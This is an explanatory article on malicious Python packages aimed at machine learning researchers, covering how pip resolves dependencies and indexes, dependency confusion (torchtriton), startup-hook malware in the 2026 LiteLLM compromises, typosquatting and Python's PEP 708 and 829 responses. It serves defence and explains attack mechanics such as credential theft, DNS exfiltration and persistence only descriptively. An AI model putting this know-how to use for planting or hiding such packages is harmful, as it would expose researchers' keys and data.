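# Malicious packages and dependency attacks on machine learning researchers' machines

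## How machine learning researchers install software

A malicious package is code that an attacker publishes or secretly alters so that other people will install and run it. Machine learning researchers make good targets because they build experiments from many packages written by strangers, often want new versions early, and work on machines that hold cloud account keys and sometimes model weights, the learned numbers in a trained model. One early case was torchtriton, a counterfeit package that reached users of test builds of the PyTorch framework in December 2022. Two years later, an intruder compromised Ultralytics, a computer vision library. In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, which passes requests to many language-model providers, as well as PyTorch Lightning, Mistral's Python package and Microsoft's agent-framework.

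A vulnerability is usually an honest mistake that does harm only when somebody exploits it, whereas a malicious package does harm as soon as its code runs. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found at least one vulnerable version in about three quarters of the open-source language-model projects that declare their dependencies. The usual answer to a vulnerability is to update quickly, but this can expose researchers to malicious releases, which are most dangerous when they are new and nobody has caught them yet.

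### From the typed line to files on disk

A researcher who wants to run a language model on a graphics card might type `pip install vllm`. vLLM is an engine for running and serving language models, and pip is the usual installer for packages in Python, the main programming language of machine learning.

The word `vllm` names a package, a bundle of code published under a name and a version number. The command does not specify where to find it, so pip uses its default index (a server from which people install packages), the Python Package Index, or PyPI. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) reported that PyPI had 627,810 projects and noted that anyone can publish there after a basic registration and an email check. Project names must be unique within an index, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*, but two indexes can hold different packages under the same name. A package's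 name can also differ from the name used to import its code, so installing `foo` may supply a module that can be imported only as `bar`.

The pip documentation divides an install into four stages, and the first is to work out what the user asked for. `vllm` accepts any version, `vllm==0.12.0` accepts only that version, and `vllm>=0.12.0` accepts that version or any later one. The last form is an open version range. Pip picks the latest stable version that fits, so with an open range it may install a release published after the user wrote the requirement.

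Then pip resolves the dependencies, the other packages that vLLM needs. PyPI Stats' *vllm* page lists at least 42 for version 0.12.0, including numpy for arithmetic, fastapi for running a web service, and the client libraries of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each of these may have requirements of its own. A package installed only because another package needs it is a transitive dependency, and the researcher never typed its name. Because pip does not know the whole tree at the start, it has to download files to read what each package requires, then look up those requirements in turn.

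Several branches of the tree may require the same package. Mahon and colleagues give the example of a program that needs packages A and B, where A requires version 1.5 or later of package D and B requires 1.7 or later. Version 1.7 or later satisfies both. If no version satisfies every requirement, pip goes back and tries other combinations. Dependency chains can be long. The cloud software package cdk-sns-notify, an extreme case with the second-longest chain in the study, has 49 dependencies spread over 22 levels. Malicious code at the bottom of such a chain ends up on the same disk as the package at the top.

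The package files come in one of two forms. A wheel is ready to install, so pip only needs to copy its contents to the right places on the disk. A source distribution contains raw code that pip must first build on the researcher's machine. In many packages, this build runs a script named `setup.py` during the install (*On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages*, 2023). Build tools are packages too, and Mohanty and Devasthale (2026) point out in *Why you should use Fromager to build your Python dependency trees* that build-time dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a source build can install software that isn't listed among the program's runtime dependencies.

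Finally, pip copies everything into place, dependencies before the packages that need them. The destination is usually a virtual environment, a separate Python installation for one project, so that two projects can use conflicting versions of the same library. Code inside a virtual environment runs with the permissions of the user who started it and can read whatever that user can read, so the environment is not a security boundary, though people sometimes mistake it for one. During the four stages, neither pip nor anyone else evaluates what the code does.

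### How much code arrives

The 42 names are only the top layer for vLLM. Red Hat (2026) drew up a half-joking depth chart of what lies beneath the one-line install, from the typed command through separate PyTorch builds for each type of accelerator to building the entire dependency tree from source. At the bottom is a build of the xFormers library that shipped without its kernels for AMD hardware, which nobody noticed until it crashed on an AMD accelerator weeks later. Malicious code in a compiled file that leaves the program working is more likely to go unnoticed than this accidental fault, which caused a crash.

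In *ResearchEnvBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of whole software environments. They had AI coding agents set up 44 research repositories, each in a container that started with only the graphics driver. The repositories had been created since January 2024 and had at least 100 GitHub stars each. The environments averaged 6.1 to 6.9 gigabytes, depending on the agent. For Meta's sapiens repository, two agents each installed more than 11 gigabytes, but the code still did not run because one compiled component was missing.

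Much of the installed software is not needed for the task at hand. In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) traced which files 15 machine learning containers opened while they trained, tuned or served a model, and found that up to 80% of a container's size went unused. The images date from 2020 to 2022, and the proportion may have changed since. Unused packages can still be dangerous, because some malicious code runs even if the researcher never uses the package it came in.

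Researchers also move between projects, which often depend on different packages. Across 52 language-model repositories, Liu and colleagues counted 388 third-party packages. Of all the packages in use, including Python's standard library, 60% appeared only once, while a few, including torch, appeared in nearly every repository. A researcher who tries five new projects therefore installs the same few common packages each time, along with a handful that few people use or monitor.

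### What is different about research

An operations team that runs a product can choose software versions, test them, and copy them to every server. Some research groups do the same, but several habits of research work make this harder.

Researchers use unfinished software. Besides stable releases, PyTorch offers a preview version, rebuilt every night, which its install page describes as "not fully tested and supported". People install it to get new features, and sometimes because they need it to use new hardware. In the PyTorch forum post *PyTorch cannot detect RTX 5080 (requires CUDA 12.8)*, the owner of a new graphics card had learned that no build based on CUDA 12.4 or 12.5 could detect the card. (CUDA is Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics processors.) The user needed a nightly build, but had chosen the one for CUDA 12.4, which didn't work either. By default, pip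 ignores pre-releases like these, so nightly users add a flag to allow them.

Where the code comes from also depends on the hardware. PyTorch keeps a separate index address for each platform, and the instructions for torchtune, PyTorch's library for adapting language models, tell users of the nightly build that they will probably have to edit the end of the address to match their CUDA version. Thousands of people thus learn to paste and edit server addresses routinely. With pip's `--index-url` option, the new address replaces PyPI. With `--extra-index-url`, pip searches both indexes and installs the best version it finds, without giving either index priority. The maintainers of pip call this unsafe for packages that exist only on the private index, because an attacker can publish a package with the same name on the public one. This attack is called dependency confusion, and it was used to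 distribute torchtriton.

Much research code is never published to a package index. pip can install it directly from a code repository, including from a named branch, which the owner can update at any time. Two colleagues who run the same install command a day apart may get different code, with no version number to distinguish the two copies.

The instructions that come with research code are also often incomplete. In 2021 *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects* reported that only 42 of 74 projects had a list of requirements that installed without trouble. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 30 of 52 repositories had a dependency file, with about 12 entries on average. After Wang and colleagues' coding agents had finished, roughly a quarter of the imports in the code still could not be resolved, and in more than half of the repositories the project's own program failed on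 a single graphics card. People would probably do better than these agents, but they start from the same files. When a module is missing, they do what Wang and colleagues call "a quick install", which means typing the name from the error message after `pip install` and trying again. Nobody reviews that command, and the name in the error message may not be the package's name on the index.

Researchers often put the install command in the first block of a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable blocks of code. On a hosted service that starts each session from a clean machine, everyone who runs the notebook repeats the install.

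On shared university clusters, researchers tend to manage their own software environments. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes research students doing this and calls drift between their environments "ubiquitous". It gives no baseline figure, arguing that nobody can measure drift without a managed layer. The claim that drift is ubiquitous is plausible, but it is an assertion in a paper that proposes such a layer. Because researchers manage their own environments, a cluster's administrators may have no list of who installed a malicious release when it is reported.

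Lastly, researchers rebuild their environments from scratch when they start a new project, move to a new node, or hit a conflict they can't resolve. Wang and colleagues' agents took 7 to 13 minutes on average to set up an environment, so rebuilding is quick. Rebuilding matters because pip normally keeps an installed package if its version is suitable, but in an empty environment it installs the newest permitted version of every package in the dependency tree, unless the researcher has fixed the versions.

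The more often a laboratory makes fresh installs, the more likely it is to pick up a malicious release that is available only briefly. Suppose such a release stays up for one hour, and the laboratory's laptops, notebooks and cluster jobs make 50 fresh installs of the package at random times over a 168-hour week. The chance that at least one install falls within that hour is 1 − (167/168)^50, or about 26%. With a single install that week, it is 0.6%. Real installs cluster in working hours, and an attacker can time the release to match.

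### What a research machine can reach

The best inventory of what these machines hold comes from what thieves look for. According to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), the code that attackers put into two LiteLLM releases in March 2026 collected these things:

- SSH keys, the files that let a user log in to other computers without typing a password
- credentials for cloud providers
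- secrets from Kubernetes, the system that many clusters use to run containers
- API keys, the strings that identify a paying customer to a service such as OpenAI's
- database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets

Most of these credentials are, or work like, tokens, which are strings that give whoever holds them access to an account, usually without a password or a second factor. A researcher's machine accumulates them through ordinary work, because downloading a restricted model, pushing code and logging a training run to a tracking service each require their own token. The tools keep them in files or settings that every program the user starts can read, so the user doesn't have to type them each time. LiteLLM was an especially useful target for attackers because a library of its type holds the keys for every model provider that an organisation uses.

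A malicious package may also expose unpublished source code, data sets, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. A laptop may hold only small checkpoints or none, but those on a cluster node are often in storage shared by a group, and a job that one member starts can read whatever the group's permissions allow. Even a machine with no weights on it may hold a cloud key that gives access to the storage where they are kept.

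### The stages of an attack

Attacks on this way of working pass through the same steps, and each step offers a different chance to stop them.

1. Getting the code published. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) catalogues 107 ways to get malicious code into open-source projects. Many come down to either creating confusion with a trusted name or subverting the genuine package. An attacker can also write a new package and advertise it. Imitating a name takes little more than an account on the index. Subverting a real package takes a maintainer's credentials or a hole in the project's release pipeline, the automated jobs that build the package and publish it.

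2. Getting it installed. The attacker rarely needs to contact the victim. An open version range, a transitive dependency, a mistyped name or a second index will bring the code in during somebody's normal work.

3. Getting it run. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) separates code that runs during installation, code that runs when a program imports the package, and code that runs when a program calls the package's functions. In an older collection of malicious packages from several languages, *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), 56% acted on installation. Python has a further possibility, the startup hook, a file that Python processes every time it starts. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* (2026) describes a LiteLLM release of October 2026 that contained code of this type.

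4. Stealing credentials. The code searches the files and settings within its reach and sends what it finds to a server that the attacker controls. This step needs an outgoing network connection, which a research machine generally has, because it downloads packages, data and models all day.

5. Using the credentials elsewhere. The thief can now act from another computer, as the victim, after the victim has deleted the package. A cloud key may open storage or rented graphics processors. If the haul includes a token for publishing on PyPI, the thief can release altered versions of the victim's own packages, and the people who install those are next.

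## When the code in an installed package runs

Code that pip has copied to a disk does nothing until a process runs it. Anyone who learns that a machine received a malicious release needs to know whether the malicious code has run, which depends on where in the package the attacker put it. It can run during the build of a source distribution, on import, when a program calls a function, or whenever Python starts. It runs with the permissions of the user who started the process.

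### Building a source distribution

Pip runs nothing from a wheel while installing it, but building a source distribution runs the package's own code. The user types the same `pip install` either way and may not notice which format pip downloaded. Pip sometimes starts a build just to find a candidate version's dependencies, so it can run code from a version it then rejects. Installing from a code repository always involves a build, so researchers who get their code that way face this risk.

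Build code has the permissions of whoever ran the command, or full control of the machine if that person ran pip as administrator. It can leave very little evidence, because pip normally builds in a temporary directory, deletes it afterwards and hides the build's output unless something fails. The remaining evidence is network logs and any files the code wrote elsewhere. In *Development log* (2026), ffy00, a developer of the standard Python interpreter, advises people to use `--only-binary`, the pip option that refuses source distributions. With this option, a package without a wheel for the user's platform will not install.

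### Importing a package and calling its functions

When a program imports a module, Python runs all the top-level code in the module's file. That code usually imports other modules, so one line in a notebook can run code from dozens of packages. The malicious file stays in the package's directory, where an investigator can compare it with the project's public source, but its presence doesn't prove that any program imported it. Running the code sometimes leaves other traces. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the Mistral attack tells people to treat every secret on a machine as compromised if somebody installed and imported version 2.4.6 of `mistralai` there, and to look for a file named `transformers.pyz` in the temporary directory of Linux machines.

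Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, supports "lazy" imports, which load a module only when the program first uses it (*What's new in Python 3.15*, Python documentation). Malicious code at the top of a lazily imported module would run at that first use, or never if the program doesn't use the module.

Code inside a function runs only when a program calls that function, and an attacker can make it very hard to spot. In *Idea*, a thread on Python's developer forum about making users approve startup files package by package, one participant described a wheel that always does its advertised job but whose compiled code occasionally, at random, also does something malicious. An investigator might find only a compiled file that looks like all the others. The participant thought nobody had done this yet because easier methods still worked.

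### Starting Python

Whenever Python starts, it loads a module named `site`, which works out where to look for packages. According to the Python documentation's *site* page, this module also reads every file ending in `.pth` in site-packages, the directory where pip puts what it installs. Most lines in a `.pth` file name extra directories to search, but Python executes any line that begins with `import`. Python then tries to import `sitecustomize`, which administrators use for local settings, and `usercustomize`, which does the same for one user. An installed package can supply any of these files.

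A startup hook installed by a package runs whenever Python starts, such as when someone runs a script, opens a notebook, types `pip list`, or launches an editor that uses Python in the background. The program doesn't have to use the package.

Code in an installed package runs with the permissions of whoever starts Python, who may not be the person who installed the package. If one lab member installs a package with a malicious hook into a shared environment, the hook runs with the permissions of each colleague who later uses that environment and can read that colleague's keys.

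A hook in a virtual environment runs only when that environment's Python starts. By default, virtual environments ignore hooks in the system-wide and per-user directories. Hooks in the per-user directory (under `~/.local/lib` on Linux) run whenever the user starts a Python of the same version outside an isolated environment. A malicious package in a virtual environment could write a hook there once its code runs, so the per-user directory is worth checking too.

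Startup hooks are easier to find than code inside modules, because the files sit at the top level of site-packages and few packages need them. A participant in the *Idea* thread found only two `.pth` files, from setuptools and coverage, in a test environment full of random packages. Starting Python with `-S` skips the hooks, but Python then cannot find installed packages, so few people could work that way.

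### LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing credential to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 13 minutes apart. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in `proxy_server.py`, part of the proxy that runs LiteLLM as a server, and it ran when a program imported the proxy module. By Snyk's account, a researcher who installed 1.82.7 but used LiteLLM only as a library, without loading the proxy, did not trigger it.

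According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the March attack, version 1.82.8 had the same code in `proxy_server.py` and added a startup hook, `litellm_init.pth`. Once this version was installed in an environment, the malicious code ran every time Python started there, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

The hook also led to the attack's discovery. The malicious code started a second Python process, which ran the same hook and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, while he was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor. He traced the fault to a 34,628-byte `.pth` file and published his findings. The attackers had not intended to start an endless chain of processes, and without it the theft could have gone unnoticed for longer.

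PyPI's *Incident Report* says the malware in both versions "ran on install", but this is wrong for 1.82.7. Snyk and LiteLLM both place that version's malicious code in the proxy module, and ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the security company Endor Labs found the same. Installing the wheel only put the file on the disk.

Installing litellm 1.82.8 was enough in practice to trigger its malicious code, as Willison (2026) says in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. This version installed a startup hook, which Python reads while it is starting. The pip process that installed the hook had already started, so the code had to wait for the next Python process, which on a working machine may start within seconds. Snyk says the code could run "during pip install itself". That is true of any later pip command, and of an install that launches another Python process once the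 hook is in place, but the documented startup sequence doesn't support it for the pip process that first copies the file.

The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only if something loaded the proxy, but a single `pip list` in an environment with 1.82.8 would have run it. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed or run either version to treat all credentials on the machine as compromised. This is sensible advice because few people can prove that no program imported the proxy module.

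### Why uninstalling does not undo an infection

`pip uninstall` deletes the files listed in a package's RECORD file. The `.pth` file in version 1.82.8 was on that list, so uninstalling would have removed the hook. But pip is itself a Python program, so starting it in the infected environment runs the hook again before pip deletes anything. Downgrading with pip has the same problem.

By that time the code may have installed something that doesn't depend on the package. The March malware wrote a script into the user's configuration directory and registered it with the operating system as a service, with the description "System Telemetry Service". Every five minutes the script fetched an address from a server, to download and run a program from it. When Snyk examined it, the server was returning links to YouTube videos, but the attackers could have replaced them with a link to a real program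 at any time. If the malware found a credential for a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to install the same script on every node, including nodes where nobody had installed LiteLLM.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026, in version 1.107.0. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found two startup hooks in that version. A `.pth` file loaded a program that stole credentials, and a `sitecustomize.py` file started a background process that every hour repeated the theft and fetched more code from a server. The Japanese firm GMO Flatt Security found a safeguard against the code running twice at once, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*. The March malware lacked an effective safeguard, which is how McMahon noticed it.

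The clean-up advice in October took account of the hooks. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the advice was not to run pip first, but to delete the malicious files from the shell, stop the background process, and preferably rebuild the environment from scratch with version 1.106.2. LiteLLM also warned that not finding the files does not prove that a machine is clean.

Rebuilding is also safer than repairing because pip lets one package overwrite another's files, and malicious code that has run can alter any file the user running it can write to. A tampered copy of numpy would remain after the package that tampered with it was removed. As another participant in the *Idea* thread pointed out, a checking tool inside the infected environment is no more trustworthy than the rest of it, because an attacker can also change pip and its modules. The check has to run from a separate Python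 installation.

Cleaning or updating the machine cannot take back credentials that the malware has already sent. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) quotes Ilyas Makari of the security company Aikido, who advises anyone who installed version 1.107.0 to replace their credentials even if they have since updated. If the hourly process is still running when the owner creates new keys, it can steal those as well.

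### Packages that nobody chose

Python has no permissions for individual packages. pip installs requested packages and their dependencies in the same directory, and Python runs them as the same user, usually in the same process. A small library for formatting dates therefore has the same access to a researcher's cloud keys as the training framework that depends on it.

McMahon got LiteLLM as a transitive dependency of a plugin he was testing. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* names DSPy, Agno, Guardrails and Camel-AI as packages that depend on LiteLLM directly. A researcher who installed DSPy that morning to experiment with prompts could have received a malicious version of LiteLLM without having heard of it.

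A researcher who had LiteLLM 1.82.7 installed was at risk only if something in the program loaded the proxy module. Version 1.82.8 used a startup hook, so the researcher was at risk even if the program never used LiteLLM. This makes a startup hook especially useful to an attacker who compromises a minor package deep in the dependency tree.

### What Python's maintainers have changed

The March attack revived an old request to remove code execution from `.pth` files. ffy00 argued against it because many tools rely on the feature. The interpreter also has to trust the files on its disk, so an attacker who can install a package can hijack Python's startup in other ways or replace a widely imported module. ffy00 concluded that people should regard an environment as compromised once a malicious package is installed in it.

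The maintainers chose a narrower change, which Warsaw (2026) formally proposed in *PEP 829*. It adds a second type of startup file, which ends in `.start`. Each line names a function in an installed module, and Python calls that function at startup. Files ending in `.pth` will eventually go back to listing directories only. The Steering Council, which decides on such proposals, accepted this one on 24 April 2026, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*, and it took effect in Python 3.15.

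Python will phase out the old mechanism over several versions. Versions 3.15 to 3.17 still execute the `import` lines in a `.pth` file unless a `.start` file of the same name is beside it. Versions 3.18 and 3.19 will ignore those lines silently, and 3.20 will ignore them with a warning. Python releases one such version a year, so 3.18 should arrive in 2029. People who stay on older versions will keep the old behaviour.

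Python's developers disagreed about whether to call this a security improvement. Supporters said that a list of a package's files would now show whether it runs code at startup, and that reviewers can inspect a named function more easily than a long encoded string. Warsaw also hoped that a later version could let administrators decide which packages may use the mechanism. One critic in the *PEP 829* discussion feared that people would be misled and wanted the proposal to say that it was "not in any way a security feature". When the Steering Council announced its decision there, it asked Warsaw to acknowledge that a malicious package could still run code at startup.

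The October attack supports the critics' argument. Python 3.15, released 12 days earlier, would still have executed the `.pth` file in LiteLLM 1.107.0 because there was no `.start` file beside it. Even the versions that ignore executable lines in `.pth` files will load `sitecustomize.py`, which the proposal does not change.

A check at publication or installation might have done more against both attacks. The *Idea* thread began with a proposal that installers refuse or flag `.pth` files and top-level `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize` modules unless the user or the installer's developers had approved the package. Others preferred to have PyPI quarantine any project that suddenly started including such files, because users learn to click through warnings and many installs run unattended. Either rule could have caught 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, but not 1.82.7, which changed an ordinary module and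 added no startup file.

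## Packages that share or imitate a trusted name

The LiteLLM attackers had to steal a publishing credential. An attacker without one can still exploit a trusted name through dependency confusion or typosquatting. Typosquatting means registering a name that closely resembles a trusted one and waiting for somebody to mistype or misremember the real one.

### How torchtriton reached nightly users

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's own build of Triton, a language for writing GPU code. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) explains that PyTorch served torchtriton from an index that people were supposed to use together with PyPI. Nobody had registered the name on PyPI, so an attacker was able to register it and upload a version with malicious code added.

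People who installed a PyTorch nightly build with pip on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's version as a transitive dependency of `torch`. Stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch learned of the malicious package at about 4:40 pm GMT on Friday 30 December and published a notice the next day, without estimating how many machines had received the package.

The notice explained that pip had chosen the attacker's package because PyPI "takes precedence". Pip has no such rule.

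### How pip chooses between two indexes

According to pip's documentation, pip chooses the best version of a package, whichever index holds it. A bug report by theherk (2016), *pip install installing from extra-index-url first*, gives a real example. theherk had a private package with the same name as an unrelated one on PyPI, and had set the private index as the main index and PyPI as the extra one. The install command asked for version 2.0.0 or later. The private index held 2.1.0 and PyPI held 2.2.0, so the rule favored the unrelated package.

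Stufft lists the steps that pip follows, and applied to this case they run as follows:

1. Pip lists all the files for that name on both indexes, so version 2.1.0 and version 2.2.0 are both candidates.
2. If the user has recorded hashes (fingerprints of the expected files), pip discards any file that doesn't match. With no recorded hashes, both candidates remain.
3. Pip discards files built for another operating system or Python version. Assume that both candidates fit.
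4. Pip picks the best remaining version, regardless of which index it came from. It installs 2.2.0 from PyPI.

The first row below is theherk's case, and the others follow from the same rule.

| Version requested | On the private index | On PyPI | What pip installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 or later | 2.1.0 | 2.2.0 | 2.2.0 from PyPI |
| 2.0.0 or later | 2.1.0 | 99.0.0 | 99.0.0 from PyPI |
| 2.0.0 or later | 2.3.0 | 2.2.0 | 2.3.0 from the private index |
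| Exactly 2.1.0 | 2.1.0 | 2.2.0 | 2.1.0 from the private index |
| Exactly 2.1.0 | 2.1.0 | 2.1.0 | 2.1.0, with no guarantee of which index |

PyTorch supported its statement about precedence by linking to issue 8606 in pip's public tracker, "index-url extra-index-url install priority order", which concerns adding a priority order that pip lacks. In the forum thread *How to handle Security blocking PyPi.org*, a pip maintainer wrote that the team did not fundamentally oppose the idea, but that nobody had proposed a version that answered all the questions and handled the transition acceptably.

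PyTorch's explanation that PyPI takes precedence is close to right about the outcome, because an attacker can choose any version number and so can nearly always outrank the real package. It could still mislead somebody trying to prevent the next attack, because it suggests that making PyPI the extra index might help, but theherk had already done that and pip still installed the PyPI package.

Specifying an exact version is not a reliable defence either. theherk found that pip followed the order of the indexes in this case, but pip's documentation doesn't guarantee that behaviour. If the chosen version is available from several places, pip treats the copies as interchangeable. An attacker who knows the version number can publish a counterfeit under it, and only a hash check would tell the two files apart.

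The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities also lists the problem, as *CVE-2018-20225*. Safety's page for the entry records that an attacker can exploit it only if the package's name is still free on the public index, and that some people regard the behaviour as intended and hold users responsible for using the extra-index option safely. Brabban later tested pip in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url* and found that it still installed the higher-numbered public package. *PEP 766*, a draft standard from Python Enhancement Proposals, calls pip's rule "version priority" and argues, correctly, that it isn't unsafe in itself, because the danger comes from adding an index that might hold malicious packages. However, most researchers use PyPI, where anyone can publish.

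### What the counterfeit package stole

The attacker's package contained a compiled program that ran when code imported `triton`. According to PyTorch's notice, PyTorch doesn't import `triton` by default. However, the nightly builds included a new feature, `torch.compile`, that generates Triton code for graphics cards, so people who had installed a nightly to try it were especially likely to trigger the program.

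The program collected the machine's name, the username, the current directory, the addresses of its DNS servers and all the environment variables, the settings that a process inherits from the program that started it. Researchers often keep API keys and cloud credentials in these variables. The program also read:

- `/etc/hosts` and `/etc/passwd`, which list known network names and the machine's user accounts
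- the user's `.gitconfig` file, which holds settings for the version-control program Git
- everything in the `.ssh` directory, where people keep their login keys
- the first 1,000 files in the home directory

The malware could only upload files smaller than 99,999 bytes, which ruled out almost any model checkpoint. SSH keys are far smaller, so it could still upload keys that might give access to a cluster where checkpoints were stored.

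The stolen data left the machine as encrypted DNS queries. DNS is the system that translates names such as pytorch.org into network addresses. A program can put data into the name it looks up, and the server that answers for that domain receives it. Filters that inspect only web traffic don't detect this. The malicious program sent its queries through an outside DNS server, so a network that let machines use only its own DNS servers would probably have blocked them.

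PyTorch published a command that located the `triton` package without importing it and checked for the malicious program. A positive result didn't show that the program had run. PyTorch told affected people to uninstall torchtriton and the three main PyTorch packages, then empty pip's cache, because pip might otherwise reinstall the same file from it. PyTorch described no startup hook or background service like those in the LiteLLM attacks, so removing the package probably removed the malicious code.

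The notice didn't tell people to replace their keys, although the program had read them. The cloud security company Wiz gave that advice in *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI*. Wiz also wrote that everyone who had downloaded a nightly build during those days had infected their machine. That is too broad, because PyTorch said only Linux installs made with pip were affected, and the program had to be imported to run.

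### The uploader's claim of harmless intent

The person who uploaded the package claimed that they had no malicious intent and had deleted all the data. Wiz pointed out that nobody had verified these claims and advised people to revoke any secrets that the program could have read. Probably nobody could have verified the deletion, because the data had gone to servers outside the victims' control and copies could have existed elsewhere.

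Security researcher Alex Birsan had earlier used dependency confusion without harmful intent, and his 2021 article made the attack widely known and gave it its name. He found the names of companies' internal packages in publicly accessible files, then registered those names on the public indexes for JavaScript, Python and Ruby. His code ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, and reported back through DNS queries. Birsan worked within the companies' bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find security flaws, or under private agreements. He collected only enough data to identify the affected machines, such as the username, the machine's name and the install path.

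Whoever uploaded torchtriton collected the same details but also took SSH keys and the contents of people's files, which a demonstration does not need. Even if the uploader was telling the truth, the victims' private keys had left their machines and were no longer safe to use.

Dependency confusion became a recognised attack with Birsan's article, but theherk had reported the underlying behaviour five years earlier.

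### Tying a package name to its source

PyTorch renamed the dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. It also withdrew the nightly packages that depended on torchtriton, and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and transfer the old name to PyTorch. Reserving a name works with every installer and requires nothing from users. The dummy should have a low version number, or pip would install it instead of the real package. The project has to reserve every name it serves privately, on every public index that its users combine with its own. Stufft notes that this isn't always possible, because a name may be too generic or an index may forbid defensive registration.

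Users can avoid the problem by installing from a single index, using `--index-url` without `--extra-index-url`. That index must then hold every dependency, so some organisations run a mirror of PyPI.

Another approach is to bind a package to one index, so that the installer looks for it nowhere else. Pipenv, a tool that manages a project's packages, records this choice when the user names an index in the install command. Pipenv's *Package Indexes* gives the example of installing `torch` from PyTorch's index. Pipenv used to let people search several indexes without specifying which one each package should come from, but deprecated this for security reasons. The installer uv also lets users choose an index for each package.

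Binding works only if someone knows which names to bind. A rule for `torch` alone might not have covered `torchtriton`, which few nightly users had reason to know about. If the installer looked up unlisted packages on PyPI, it would still have fetched the attacker's copy.

An installer can also search the indexes in order and stop at the first one that has the package name, whatever versions the others offer. uv does this by default. This protects against a higher version number on a later index, but the order matters. uv originally tried the main index before any extra ones, according to the explanation of its code change *tweak the order of index priority*. With PyPI as the main index and PyTorch's as the extra one, that order would have led uv to install the counterfeit torchtriton. uv now tries the extra indexes first and would have found the genuine package.

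A proposal to add the same method to pip has this flaw. Ashutosh0x (2026), in *Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion*, offered code for an optional mode that searches the main index first, then the extra ones. Someone who left PyPI as the main index would still receive a counterfeit like torchtriton. To benefit, they would have to make the private index the main one, which, unlike in theherk's case, would now work. Pip's maintainers asked how the design compared with uv's. Neither the option list in pip's documentation nor the highlights of pip 26.2 in PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) include such a mode. (PyPA is the group that maintains pip.)

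Stopping at the first index has drawbacks too. It can prevent legitimate uses of multiple indexes, such as when one supplies extra builds of PyPI packages for particular hardware. If the first index holds only an old version of a package, the user may be unable to get a newer one from another index. And if a private index stops serving a name, the search continues to PyPI, where an attacker may have registered it.

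### PEP 708 and why it failed

In February 2023, soon after the torchtriton attack, Stufft wrote PEP 708, a formal proposal to change how Python's package indexes work. Stufft argued that an installer can't tell from a name alone whether packages on two indexes are the same project. Users sometimes want the indexes merged, but merging them can also let an attacker in.

The proposal therefore let indexes declare that packages with the same name were related. An index's operators could state that one of their packages "tracks" a package of the same name elsewhere, as a mirror would. A project's owner could instead list all the indexes where the project appears, and installers would trust the list only if every index agreed on it. If an installer found one name on several indexes without a valid declaration, it would stop with an error unless the user had specified where the package should come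 from.

In the torchtriton case, an installer that followed the proposal would have found the name on both PyPI and PyTorch's index. The attacker could have put a false list on PyPI, but not the matching one on PyTorch's index, so the install would have failed without delivering the malicious code. Nightly users would have been unable to install anything until somebody removed the counterfeit package or they configured the source themselves. Stufft acknowledged that an attacker could use this to break installs, which is much less harmful than stealing keys.

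Paul Moore, who had authority over the proposal, accepted it provisionally. Final acceptance required working versions in PyPI, at least one other index and pip. PyPI added its part in 2024, but the developer who wrote it ran out of time and backing before getting to the others. Installers and indexes each gained little from supporting the scheme unless the other did too.

Most people who filled in PyPI's new field misunderstood it. In the discussion that Moore (2026) opened in *Proposal*, a PyPI administrator reported that 813 of the 880 entries pointed to the project's source code and only 13 to a package index. One user had made seven of those 13, and most of the rest were broken links.

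Moore formally rejected PEP 708 in spring 2026. He thought a security standard nobody implemented was blocking other work, and hoped index priority would offer a better way forward. Another participant objected that index priority is not a direct substitute, because each affected user has to set up "a whole lot of fiddly configuration". That objection is sound, because although uv's default would have stopped the torchtriton attack for uv users, pip users who install from two indexes remain exposed unless they or the project take precautions.

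### Names that only look right

Typosquatting works through PyPI alone. The user requests the wrong name and receives the package registered under it, so rules about which index to search don't help, and a lock file would record the wrong name. Machine learning researchers are vulnerable because they often install tools that are only days old, before they have learned the exact names, and because a package's name may differ from the name used to import it. Language models also generate plausible names for packages that don't exist, which attackers can then register.

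In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were attracting worldwide attention, somebody uploaded packages named `deepseeek` and `deepseekai` to PyPI. Positive Technologies, the security company that found them, reported that the packages posed as tools for using DeepSeek and stole environment variables when the user ran the command that the packages had installed.

PyPI removed the packages quickly. Positive Technologies counted 222 downloads, 36 through pip or a tool that automatically copies PyPI for mirrors and 186 through browsers and other software. There were probably far fewer victims, because automated copying inflates download counts and a download doesn't show that anyone ran the code.

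## Genuine packages released by an intruder

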